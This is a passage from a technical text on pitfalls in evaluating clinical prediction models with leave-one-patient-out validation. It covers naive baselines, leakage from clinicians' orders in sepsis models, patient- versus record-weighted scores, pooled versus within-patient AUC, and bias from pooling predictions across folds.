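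Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, met this problem when they modelled how doctors choose drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. They had records from 1,565 patients and eight treatment options. In a single decision tree, the previous treatment dominated one side of the tree, and the same rules reappeared under each drug. They therefore split the decision into whether to switch and what to switch to:

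$$P(\text{treatment } k) = (1-p_s)\,\mathbb{1}[k = \text{previous}] + p_s\,\tilde p(k)$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of a switch, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\tilde p(k)$ is the probability of choosing treatment $k$ if a switch occurs, and it is zero for the previous treatment. For one large group of patients, $p_s$ was below 7%.

The split version had an AUC of 0.928, barely different from the single tree's 0.920. Its advantage is that an analyst can score the two parts separately. The split version suits arthritis, where visits are months apart, better than intensive care, where staff adjust doses continually. On sepsis data, it did slightly worse than the single tree (0.860 against 0.869).

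### Comparing the model with each patient's usual state

Some states fluctuate around a personal average instead of staying at the last value. For these, always predicting the patient's usual state is a stronger baseline. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) showed that this baseline can explain much of a model's apparent success. For some measures of mood, it accounted for over 80% of the variance in the data.

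They used phone location data from two public datasets to predict whether a person was stressed or happy each day, keeping 15 students from one dataset and 31 members of a university community from the other. They trained each model on one person's days. The table compares the best model's error rate with that of always guessing the person's most common state.

| People and outcome | Error of the personal baseline | Error of the model |
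|---|---|---|
| Students, stress | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| University community, happiness | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| University community, stress | 25.2% | 23.4% |

None of the models was significantly better than the personal baseline. When DeMasi and colleagues predicted the level of stress or happiness instead of a yes or no, the models did slightly worse than the personal average in all three cases. Yet the same models easily beat a population baseline, which predicts the same state for everybody.

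DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed studies that predicted mood or stress from sensors. About 77% of the studies reported no personal baseline, so readers could not tell whether the models had learned anything about changes within a person. Only one study tested statistically whether its model improved on each person's historical average, and that study found no improvement.

These datasets came from the general population. DeMasi and colleagues point out that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the baseline easier to beat. They also calculated each person's usual state from the whole dataset, including days after the one they were predicting, so their baseline was slightly stronger than it could be in practice. But they held out one day at a time, so the models could train on the same person's other days. A LOPO model cannot, so the personal baseline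 would probably be harder for it to beat unless its inputs included the patient's past reports.

Which baseline is stronger depends on how slowly the state changes. Let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of a patient's daily values around that patient's own average, and $\rho$ the correlation between one day's deviation from the average and the next day's. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{carry-forward: } 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 \qquad\qquad \text{personal average: } \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

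The carry-forward baseline is better when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Its error is $0.4\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ when $\rho = 0.8$ and $1.6\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ when $\rho = 0.2$. Both baselines take little time to compute, so an analyst can report both and compare the model with the better one.

DeMasi and colleagues propose calculating each person's "user lift", which is the error of the personal baseline minus the error of the model. They then test whether the average lift is greater than zero. LOPO already gives a separate error for each patient, so the analyst can also see for which patients the model is worse than the personal baseline.

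In *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026) used a neural model to forecast vital signs over the next 12 hours in two hospital datasets. For heart rate, the model beat a simple baseline by a useful but modest margin. Predicting that heart rate would stay at its last value gave an average error of 8.8 beats per minute in London and 9.2 in Boston, compared with 7.6 and 8.3 for the model. Without this baseline, the model's error would be hard to judge.

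If patients will never report their mood once a tool is in use, neither baseline will be available, and the model can be useful without beating them. The comparison still shows whether a short questionnaire would do as well as the sensors.

### Inputs that reveal what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture, starts antibiotics and asks for more frequent checks. The doctor learns nothing new from a warning based on these actions, as in the earlier sepsis alarm example. LOPO does not expose this problem, because the held-out patient's doctors act on their suspicions in the same way as other patients' doctors.

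Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from temporal leakage. An order may be visible at prediction time and still be unsuitable as an input if the model is meant to warn before anyone suspects anything. They add that deleting the orders may not be enough, because suspicion also leads staff to measure vital signs more often.

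Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much clinicians' actions alone reveal about patient risk. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using patient and admission details and first-day charges. The charges show that somebody ordered a test or gave a drug, but not the test's result or any vital sign. The table compares these networks with published models that used full medical records.

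| Outcome | AUC, charges and admission details | AUC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The full-record models came from only two hospitals, so the gaps are not an exact measure of what physiological data add. Even so, a model can predict death with an AUC of 0.89 without any measurement of the patient's body. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model has to exceed figures like these before anyone claims it can guide individual decisions. They also describe how such a model could mislead. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out because the result is normal, the model still rates the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered.

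Such a model also depends on local habits. Albu and colleagues note that hospital procedures, as well as the patient's condition, determine which tests staff order. If a hospital orders a lactate test for every new patient, the order doesn't indicate that staff suspected a problem.

### Sepsis models scored before treatment begins

Researchers can find out how much a model adds to clinicians' own judgement by counting only the predictions it made before clinicians acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial warning system whose inputs include antibiotics. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the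 formal criteria. The study also included a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay.

| Predictions counted | AUC, Epic model | AUC, model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

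Before the first sign of treatment, the Epic model was no better than chance. Reliance on orders does not explain all of the fall from 0.62, because earlier predictions are harder and use less data. The model without orders also fell, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. If the earlier timing hurt both models equally, the Epic model's use of clinicians' actions explains only about 0.06 of its fall.

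A newer version of the model performed much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for those made before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model correctly warned of sepsis, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system.

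This is good evidence that a sepsis model can do more than repeat what treatment orders already show, but the model may still rely on other signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication, procedures and nursing assessments among the new version's inputs, and some of these may reflect concern before the first order that Wong and colleagues looked for. They also excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

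The outcome itself can depend on clinicians' judgement. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would count as not having sepsis, so a model trained on this outcome partly learns to predict clinicians' suspicion, whatever its inputs.

Clinicians can also decide to treat before a patient meets the formal criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria. A warning two hours before the patient met the criteria would therefore often come too late to help.

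### The test replays a history that the doctors produced

When an analyst tests a model on a held-out patient's day 10, the inputs reflect ten days of treatment by doctors, and the model's prediction does not affect the inputs for day 11. If staff follow the model's advice in clinical use, the next day's inputs will partly reflect its earlier output.

Suppose a patient receives drug A for the first 10 days and drug B from day 11 to day 30. In the test, the carry-forward baseline predicts whichever drug the record shows for the previous day, so it is wrong only on day 11 and right on 28 of 29 decisions (97%). If staff had instead followed its predictions every day, the patient would have stayed on drug A throughout, and the treatment would have matched the doctors' choice on only 9 of the 29 days (31%). The test does not show this because each prediction is based on the doctors' actual decisions,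 so an error on one day does not carry over to the next.

The example is extreme, because doctors who can overrule a model will usually notice some of its errors. Departing from the doctors' choice is also not necessarily harmful. The record does not show how the patient would have done on drug A after day 10, so no way of splitting the data can determine whether the advice was good.

A model's advice can change its inputs even if nobody follows it directly. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that a high-risk warning may lead a doctor to investigate more than usual, so new data no longer resemble the training data. If the model treats extra tests as a sign of danger, the investigation could raise the patient's predicted risk further.

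Researchers can partly get around the problem by giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment matched what the model would have recommended. This works only if the model stays close to current practice. If the model differs from the doctors on 10% of days, independently from day to day, the chance that all 29 of a patient's decisions match is $0.9^{29}$, or about 5%, which is about one patient in a study of 20.

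Matsson and colleagues encountered this limit with the arthritis data. The histories that matched a policy of always choosing the most common treatment for similar patients were equivalent to about 406 equally weighted patients, compared with 779 for current practice. For policies from reinforcement learning, which searches for the treatments with the best long-term results, the matching histories were equivalent to only 3 to 7 patients, so the estimates of those policies' benefits were unreliable.

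A hospital can also run a model on live data without showing its output to staff. Yang and colleagues recommend this for finding missing or late inputs and for measuring performance at the intended stage of care. It cannot measure the effects of showing doctors the predictions, so the hospital has to compare patients whose doctors see them with similar patients whose doctors do not.

### When agreement with doctors is the goal

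Some models are meant to reproduce current practice, and for them persistence is real signal. A hospital pharmacy deciding how much of each drug to prepare for tomorrow needs to predict what doctors will prescribe. Here the 95% accuracy in the hospital example is the right figure, and the carry-forward baseline may be all the pharmacy needs.

*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) gives three further reasons to model existing decisions: to explain how doctors treat a condition, to make common practice more uniform, and to evaluate alternatives to it. The paper covers decisions about arthritis, Alzheimer's disease, sepsis and chronic lung disease. Simple models that ignored patients' histories did substantially worse than those that included a few recent or summarised items from them. Withholding the previous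 treatment from such a model would make it describe practice less accurately.

Even here, a high overall score may not be enough. Evaluating an alternative policy involves dividing by the estimated probability of what the doctors did. If doctors switch treatment on 5% of days and the alternative always switches, each day on which they switched gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. If a model estimates the probability as 2.5% instead, the weight doubles to 40, although the model's accuracy may be unchanged.

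The argument is weakest when the model is supposed to improve practice. Ross and colleagues cite a finding that 19% of patients in England who were receiving intravenous antibiotics already met the criteria for switching to tablets. A model trained on past decisions would learn these delays, and scoring it by agreement with those decisions would reward them. If doctors switch a patient three days late, a model that recommends the switch on time disagrees with them on three days, while the carry-forward baseline disagrees on one.

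Ross and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting vital signs and then applying clinical guidelines to the forecasts. Among the five patients their model ranked highest each day, 88% in London and 39% in Boston had vital signs that stayed within the guideline ranges for the next 12 hours, compared with 40% and 12% across all patient-days. These results show that the model can identify stable patients, but not that switching them earlier would improve their health.

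### Checks to run alongside LOPO

For a model that is meant to inform decisions, an analyst can add these checks to a LOPO analysis, usually without collecting more data:

- Score the carry-forward and patient-specific baselines on the same held-out records as the model, using only each patient's earlier records.
- Report how many changes the model finds and how many of its predicted changes are correct.
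- Score one decision per episode, meaning one for each unbroken run on the same treatment.
- If clinicians treat the outcome as soon as they suspect it, leave out all records from the first sign of treatment onwards.

The analyst needs both figures for changes, because a model that predicts a change every day finds all 29 but is right only 5% of the time. Both figures also come from an unusual set of patients. *Estimating Treatment Effects for Depression in Longitudinal Therapy Switching Settings* (2026) notes that people who switch antidepressants can differ systematically from those who continue, since doctors switch treatments that have failed or caused side effects. With only 29 changes, both figures will be imprecise.

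When real changes in treatment are scarce, researchers can construct test cases. In *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026) altered patient descriptions so that the appropriate treatment changed, then tested whether language models changed their answers. The models often failed to make the correct change, and good results on medical exam questions did not reliably predict success. Such cases test medical knowledge and reasoning, but they do not measure how often treatment needs to change on a ward.

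Scoring one decision per episode stops a long stable period from counting as dozens of successes. The hospital study has 49 episodes, one for each patient's first treatment and one for each of the 29 changes. The analyst can score the choice that began each episode to test whether the model picks the right treatment. Testing whether it switches treatments at the right time requires choosing a day by a rule that staff could apply on that day, such as scoring the third day of each treatment. If changes are equally likely on any day, only two or three of the 49 decisions chosen this way would be changes, so in a small study the analyst may learn more by scoring every day and reporting the changes separately.

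Using the outcome to choose which prediction to evaluate can inflate a model's measured performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the newer Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. They first used the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They then evaluated the model every hour on whether sepsis would begin in the next eight hours, and the average AUC was 0.62.

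The gap is sometimes smaller. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored every prediction over a 12-hour horizon. Tuttle and colleagues averaged AUCs calculated separately for each hour since admission, so the higher rate of sepsis early in a stay did not raise their model's AUC. That may explain part of the difference.

Taking each patient's highest score also makes the result depend on record length. Suppose a model gives random scores, and patients with sepsis have 10 scores each while the others have 100. A patient with sepsis then has the higher maximum with probability 10/110, so the AUC is 0.09 instead of 0.5. If the lengths are reversed, it is 0.91. Cutting off records at first treatment can create such a difference in length, so the analyst should compare predictions made at similar times and over the same horizon.

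Measured performance also depends on the choice of cut-off. In Kamran and colleagues' study, the Epic model's AUC was 0.61 when they counted only predictions before the first order for fluids, and 0.53 when they counted only those before the first blood culture. Yang and colleagues advise deciding in advance on the cut-off and on how to treat routine orders and patients with no order, then repeating the analysis with other plausible cut-offs. A doctor may begin to worry before the earliest recorded order, so a good score on predictions made before that order does not prove that the model recognized the problem before the doctor did.

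## Unequal contributions: when some patients supply most of the records

All 20 patients in the hospital study have 30 records each, but real patients stay for different lengths of time, and staff measure some more often than others. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the number of usable screenshots per person ranged from 7 to 129,680 across 70 people. When the counts differ, a LOPO score depends on whether the analyst weights records or patients equally.

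### Record-weighted and patient-averaged scores

Let $a_i$ be the model's accuracy on the $m_i$ records of held-out patient $i$, and let $N$ be the total number of records. The two scores are

$$\text{record-weighted: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,a_i \qquad\qquad \text{patient-averaged: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

The record-weighted score estimates how often the model will be right on a randomly chosen future record. The patient-averaged score estimates how often it will be right on a random record from a randomly chosen future patient. This second quantity is the target defined earlier, expressed as accuracy instead of error.

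Suppose the hospital study still has 600 records, but one patient supplies 220 of them.

| Patients | Records each | Accuracy on each | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 95% | 209 |
| 19 | 20 | 60% | 228 |

Suppose one of 20 patients (5%) supplies 220 of the 600 records (37%), and the model classifies 95% of that patient's records correctly but only 60% of each other patient's. Accuracy is 437/600, or 72.8%, if every record counts equally, and (95 + 19 × 60)/20, or 61.8%, if every patient counts equally. Without the first patient, both scores would be 60%.

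The gap between the scores depends on how record counts and accuracy vary together:

$$\text{record-weighted} - \text{patient-averaged} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m_i, a_i)}{\bar m}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the mean number of records per patient, and the covariance is positive if the model does better on patients with more records. In the example, the covariance is 3.325, and dividing it by 30 gives the gap of 11.1 percentage points. If everyone has about the same number of records, the choice between the two scores hardly matters. *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* gives both scores for ten models in the knee surgery study, where each person contributed 5 to 10 hops. Under LOPO, the two scores never differ by more than 0.01.

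The better score depends on the intended use. If nurses respond to every alert, their workload depends on the number of records, so the record-weighted score is relevant. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the model for the next patient needs the patient-averaged score. Using the record-weighted score also means assuming that future patients will contribute records in similar proportions. If the first patient has 220 records only because they volunteered early and kept the sensor for months, the 72.8% score reflects a mix of records that the hospital is unlikely to see again.

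Statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or clinics to a treatment: they can weight every person equally or every hospital equally. *CRT-Estimands Framework* also describes giving equal weight to each month within a hospital. Similarly, when staff measure a patient hourly on bad days and twice a day on good ones, averaging within each day and then across days stops the bad days from dominating that patient's score.

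Averaging scores across folds, rather than pooling all records, can move accuracy and other scores in opposite directions. Baygin and colleagues give an example with one fold of 10 records and another of 90. Accuracy is 85.0% when the folds are averaged equally and 81.0% when the records are pooled. But F1 is 73.3% when averaged and 79.6% when pooled, because the small fold has only one positive record and a single false alarm reduces its F1 to 67%. Switching between the two methods without saying so can create a difference larger than the improvement from a new model.

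### When the number of records is related to the outcome

The patient-averaged and record-weighted scores can differ by chance, as when one patient happens to be both easy to predict and in hospital for a long time. They can also differ systematically, in which case recruiting more patients of the same kind would not close the gap. Suppose ten patients recover quickly and stay 10 days, while ten others are sicker and stay 50. If the model is right on 90% of days for the first group and 60% for the second, the patient-averaged score is 75% and the record-weighted score is 65%.

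Statisticians call this informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, here one patient's records, and its size is informative if the outcome still depends on the number of observations after accounting for the measured inputs (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014, *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*).

Sicker patients sometimes have fewer records. In a study of ageing, people in poor health may decline faster and die sooner, and so have fewer records. Teeth are another example from Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, because people with fewer teeth left tend to have worse dental health. An analyst therefore needs to look at the data before deciding whether a record-weighted score is too high or too low.

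Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, proposed a way to give each cluster equal influence. Applied to LOPO predictions, it works as follows:

1. Draw one record at random from each patient.
2. Calculate the score on those $n$ records.
3. Repeat many times and average the results.

In the example above with the 220-record patient, each draw contains 20 records, and the model gets an average of 0.95 + 19 × 0.60 = 12.35 of them right. That is 61.8%, the patient-averaged score. According to Seaman and colleagues, Williamson and colleagues showed in 2003 that an analyst can skip the resampling and weight each observation by one over the size of its cluster, and the two methods give equivalent results in large samples.

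Weighting patients equally does not correct for days that nobody recorded. If patients take off a sensor when they feel worst, a patient-averaged score still describes only the days they wore it. Seaman and colleagues show that weighting by $1/m_i$ can also describe the unrecorded observations, but only under further conditions. One is that, given the number of records a patient has, every set of that many days was equally likely to be recorded. Days after a patient's death are not missing, and the score should cover only the days the patient was alive.

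To check whether the counts are informative, an analyst can plot each patient's accuracy against their number of records, or test whether the two scores differ by more than chance would explain. The answer is rarely clear in small studies. In the earlier example, the patient with the most records (220) is also the easiest to predict, but this would happen by chance one time in 20.

If the counts are not informative, both scores estimate the same quantity, and the remaining question is which is more precise. For independent observations, Seaman and colleagues give the relative efficiency of equal cluster weights as approximately

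$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(m)\,\mathbb{E}(1/m)}$$

This is 0.64 if half the clusters have one observation and half have four. It is 0.70 in the example with the 220-record patient, so the record-weighted score would have 70% of the patient-averaged score's variance.

However, a model's errors on one patient are usually correlated. With the same record counts, the patient-averaged score is more precise once the intraclass correlation of the errors exceeds about 0.007. At an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the record-weighted score has 2.4 times the variance of the patient-averaged score, because so much of it depends on one patient. Precision is therefore seldom a good reason to prefer the record-weighted score in a small study with very unequal record counts.

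### A few people can still dominate an equal average

An extreme result can dominate the average even when every patient has equal weight. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, a non-clinical example, retested a method for predicting whether people in a building would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. The method groups people with similar preferences and trains a model for each group. In the original study, the average improvement over a general model came from two to four people with very large gains, while predictions for the others changed little or got worse.

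The replication held out one person at a time and calculated each person's percentage change in accuracy. In a dataset of 20 people in Singapore, the median improvement for the groupings based on people's own answers was about 8%, but accuracy improved by more than 500% for a few people, and the largest gains were around 3,500%. In a new dataset of 72 people, the median change was close to zero and the largest gains were up to 190%.

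These extreme gains came from expressing each gain as a percentage of the general model's accuracy, not from unequal record counts. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain of 3,500% is possible only if the general model was right less than 3% of the time for that person. If one person in 20 gains 3,500% and nobody else changes, the average gain is 175%. An analyst can avoid this distortion by reporting the median gain or the difference in percentage points, next to a plot of every person's result.

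The people who gained the most almost always gave the same answer. One answered "no change" on 225 of 231 occasions. A model trained on that person's own data was right 97% of the time but identified none of the six other answers. Listing LOPO results by person makes such cases easy to spot.

Overall, the replication concluded that the groups did not help. In the Singapore data, the best group model had a median accuracy of about 69%, compared with 52% for the general model, but always predicting the most common answer gave 64%. In the new dataset, all three were between 74% and 76%.

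### Heavily recorded patients also dominate training

Averaging the scores differently does not change the models. In the earlier example, the patient with 220 records supplies 38% of the 580 training records whenever the analyst holds out someone else. Only the model tested on that patient is trained without those records.

Suppose the model predicts tomorrow's heart rate and, for simplicity, always predicts the average of its training records. The 220-record patient averages 100 beats per minute, and each of the others averages 70. When the analyst holds out one of the others, the training average is

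$$\frac{220 \times 100 + 360 \times 70}{580} = 81.4$$

The model therefore predicts 11 beats too many for 19 of the 20 patients. The LOPO score correctly includes this error, but readers can't tell from the score alone that one patient caused it.

The remedy is to weight each training record by $1/m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number of records from its patient. When patient $i$ is held out, the fitting procedure then looks for the model $f$ that minimises

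$$\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{1}{m_k} \sum_{j=1}^{m_k} L\big(y_{kj}, f(x_{kj})\big)$$

Each patient's weights add up to 1, so each of the 19 training patients now has 5.3% of the influence, and the predicted heart rate falls to 71.6. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* recommends the same weights when every hospital or clinic should count equally, because the weights within each one then add up to 1.

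Many models include a penalty that keeps them simple, and its effect depends on the total weight of the data. The weights in the example add up to 19 instead of 580, which would make the penalty about 30 times stronger. Multiplying every weight by 580/19 corrects this. If a method does not accept weights, the analyst can draw the same number of records from each training patient, fit the model, repeat with new draws and average the predictions.

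Equal weights have a cost when some patients have very few records. If one patient has two records and another has 200, each of the first patient's records counts 100 times as much, so a single faulty measurement can distort the fit. A compromise is to give each patient a total weight of

$$\frac{m_k}{1 + (m_k - 1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation of the errors. If $\rho$ is 0, every record counts equally, and if $\rho$ is 1, every patient does. At $\rho = 0.1$, the patient with 220 records counts 1.4 times as much as one with 20, instead of 11 times as much.

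This compromise is suitable only when the record counts are not informative. Seaman and colleagues warn that when the counts are informative, regression methods that adjust for correlation in this way generally estimate neither the relationship across all records nor the relationship for a typical patient. An analyst who suspects informative counts should choose one of those two relationships to estimate and weight the records to match. Trying several weightings and keeping the one with the best LOPO score would be tuning on the held-out patients.

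### What a pooled AUC measures

To calculate a pooled AUC, the analyst combines all patients' held-out records and compares every positive record with every negative one. Many of these pairs come from two different patients. A model can therefore have a high pooled AUC by giving higher scores to patients who have the outcome often, even if it cannot predict when any of them will have it.

Suppose patients A and B each have 10 records. Eight of A's records are positive, and the model gives all 10 a score of 0.8. Two of B's records are positive, and the model gives all 10 a score of 0.2. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC within each patient is 0.5. The pooled AUC is 0.80, as the table shows.

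| Positive record from | Negative record from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 16 | 8 (all ties) |
| B | B | 16 | 8 (all ties) |
| A | B | 64 | 64 |
| B | A | 4 | 0 |
| All | All | 100 | 80 |

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which deals with repeated attempts by language models at the same problems, gives the general formula:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

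For clinical data, $\lambda$ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both records come from the same patient, which is 0.32 in the example. The AUC is 0.5 within patients and 64/68, or 0.94, between patients, so the overall AUC is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80.

The share $\lambda$ shrinks as the number of patients grows. If each of the 20 hospital patients has 6 positive and 24 negative days, 5% of the pairs compare two days from the same patient. If a model's scores then varied more between patients than from day to day, and the differences between patients were unrelated to the outcome, the model could rank every patient's own days perfectly and still have a pooled AUC of only 0.525. Scores can also differ between patients because each patient is scored by a model fitted in a different fold.

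Jacobucci and colleagues tried to separate the two parts in real data. Adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour answered short questionnaires six times a day for 28 days. The model used screenshots from the two hours before each questionnaire to predict whether the person would report suicidal thoughts. The researchers trained it on the first 70% of each person's questionnaires and tested it on the rest.

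The pooled AUC of 0.83 does not by itself show whether the model detected changes within a person, so the team added two checks. They calculated a separate AUC for each person who had both kinds of answer in the test period. They also replaced each prediction with that person's average prediction, which removes variation over time, and recalculated the pooled AUC. The difference between the two pooled AUCs measures how much the changes over time contribute. It would be zero for patients A and B, because their scores are already constant.

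The figure of 0.83 came from a model that had already seen each person's earlier answers, so it was not a LOPO result. When the team trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, AUC fell to about 0.50. Under LOPO, a model cannot learn a patient's usual state from that patient's own outcomes, but it can still infer it from inputs such as age or diagnosis, so a pooled LOPO AUC can also mostly reflect differences between patients.

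Predictions based only on how often each person has the outcome can have an AUC above chance. Pandilova, Stojmenski and colleagues (2026) studied the prediction of emotions from the brain's electrical activity in *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER*. A rule that ignored the recordings and gave each trial its participant's rate of positive labels in the training data had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68.

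Differences between patients are useful for some purposes. A nurse who has time to visit three of 20 patients needs to know who is at highest risk now, so a pooled AUC is relevant. If the nurse is instead deciding when to call a doctor to one patient, the model needs to detect changes in that patient, and the AUC within patients is the one to report. When a diagnosis is the same in all of a patient's records, $\lambda$ is 0 and only the AUC between patients can be calculated. The analyst can then combine each patient's predictions into one score and calculate the AUC across patients.

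### Patients with only one outcome

AUC requires at least one positive and one negative record, so Jacobucci and colleagues could calculate an individual AUC only for people who gave both kinds of answer. The two colon cancer patients whose images showed no cancerous tissue had no individual AUC for the same reason.

Leaving patients without an AUC out of the average is correct, as long as the analyst reports how many were left out and does not present the result as an average over all patients. Assigning them an AUC of 0.5 is misleading because it treats a missing result as evidence of chance performance. If 12 of 20 patients have an average AUC of 0.75 and the analyst assigns 0.5 to the other eight, the average drops to 0.65, even though the model's rankings have not changed.

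A missing class also limits macro-F1. This happened in the brain stimulation study, where some days lacked one of the classes, and in the thermal comfort data from Singapore, where three of the 20 people gave only two of the three possible answers.

Leaving out patients whose records all have the same outcome also brings back the imbalance in record counts. If an outcome occurs on 5% of days, independently from day to day, a patient with 10 records has a 60% chance of having no positive day, compared with 21% for a patient with 30. The remaining patients are therefore mostly those with long records or frequent events. Some will have only one positive day, so their AUC depends entirely on how the model ranked that day against their other days.

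The analyst can still use the excluded patients to measure other kinds of error. The analyst can report false alarms per day for a patient with no positive days and, for a patient with only positive days, the share of those days that the model detected. Measures of how close the predicted probabilities were to the outcomes, such as the mean squared difference, can be calculated for every patient and then averaged across patients.

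Resampling can also include these patients in an AUC. *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* (Miao, 2014) applies repeated draws to the curve used to calculate AUC. Each draw takes one record per patient, so a patient with only negative days still supplies a negative record to compare with other patients' positive ones. But records from the same patient are never compared with each other, so the result measures only the ranking between patients. For patients A and B, averaging over the draws that contain one positive and one negative record gives 0.94, although the model cannot separate either patient's good days from bad ones.

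## Pooling predictions across folds, and why the score can come out too low

In a leave-one-patient-out (LOPO) analysis, a different model scores each patient's records. When the analyst pools all the predictions to calculate a single AUC, many of the comparisons are between scores from different models.

Pooling the predictions would be harmless if all the models scored on the same scale. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) writes a model's output as $g(x) + c$, where $g(x)$ depends on the measurements and $c$ is a constant, such as the intercept of a regression. Within a fold, $c$ is the same for every record, so it cannot affect the ranking there, but it can differ between folds. Differences unrelated to the outcome would act as noise and pull the pooled AUC towards 0.5. But $c$ usually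 rises and falls with the share of positive records in the training set, which depends on which patient is left out, so the pooled AUC can fall well below 0.5.

### How leaving out a positive case lowers its score

Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, derive the effect for single records. Suppose a share $\mu$ of $N$ records is positive. After the analyst removes one record, the positive share of the training set is

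$$\frac{\mu N - 1}{N-1} \ \text{ if the record was positive,} \qquad \frac{\mu N}{N-1} \ \text{ if it was negative.}$$

When one of $N$ records is held out, the proportion of positives in the training set is $1/(N-1)$ lower if that record is positive than if it is negative. Many models predict close to this proportion when the measurements carry little information about the outcome, so they score held-out positives slightly too low and held-out negatives slightly too high. Austin and colleagues call this distributional bias.

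In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) show how pooling can make the score too low, using 20 records, five of which they labelled positive at random. Positives make up 4 of the 19 training records (21%) when a positive record is left out and 5 of the 19 (26%) when a negative one is. The pooled AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, which adds a penalty that pulls predictions towards the average.

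The same arithmetic applies to patients with repeated measurements, although Austin and colleagues do not extend the formula to them. Suppose the hospital study predicts a diagnosis, so that all 30 records of ten patients are positive and all 30 records of the other ten are negative. When a positive patient is left out, 270 of the 570 training records are positive (47.4%), compared with 300 (52.6%) when a negative patient is left out, a difference of 30/570 = 1/19.

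A model that ignores the measurements and outputs only the training average gives 0.474 to every positive record and 0.526 to every negative one. This ranks every positive record below every negative one, so the pooled AUC is 0. In use, a single such model would give all new patients the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5.

The number of records each patient has cancels out, so the shift would still be 1/19 with 3,000 records per patient. In this respect, LOPO on 600 records behaves like leave-one-out on 20 records. Leaving out one of the 600 records at a time would produce a shift of only 1/599.

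When patients have both outcomes, let $p_i$ be the positive share of patient $i$'s $m_i$ records, and $\bar p$ the positive share of all $N$ records. The training share without patient $i$ is

$$\bar p - \frac{m_i}{N - m_i}\,(p_i - \bar p)$$

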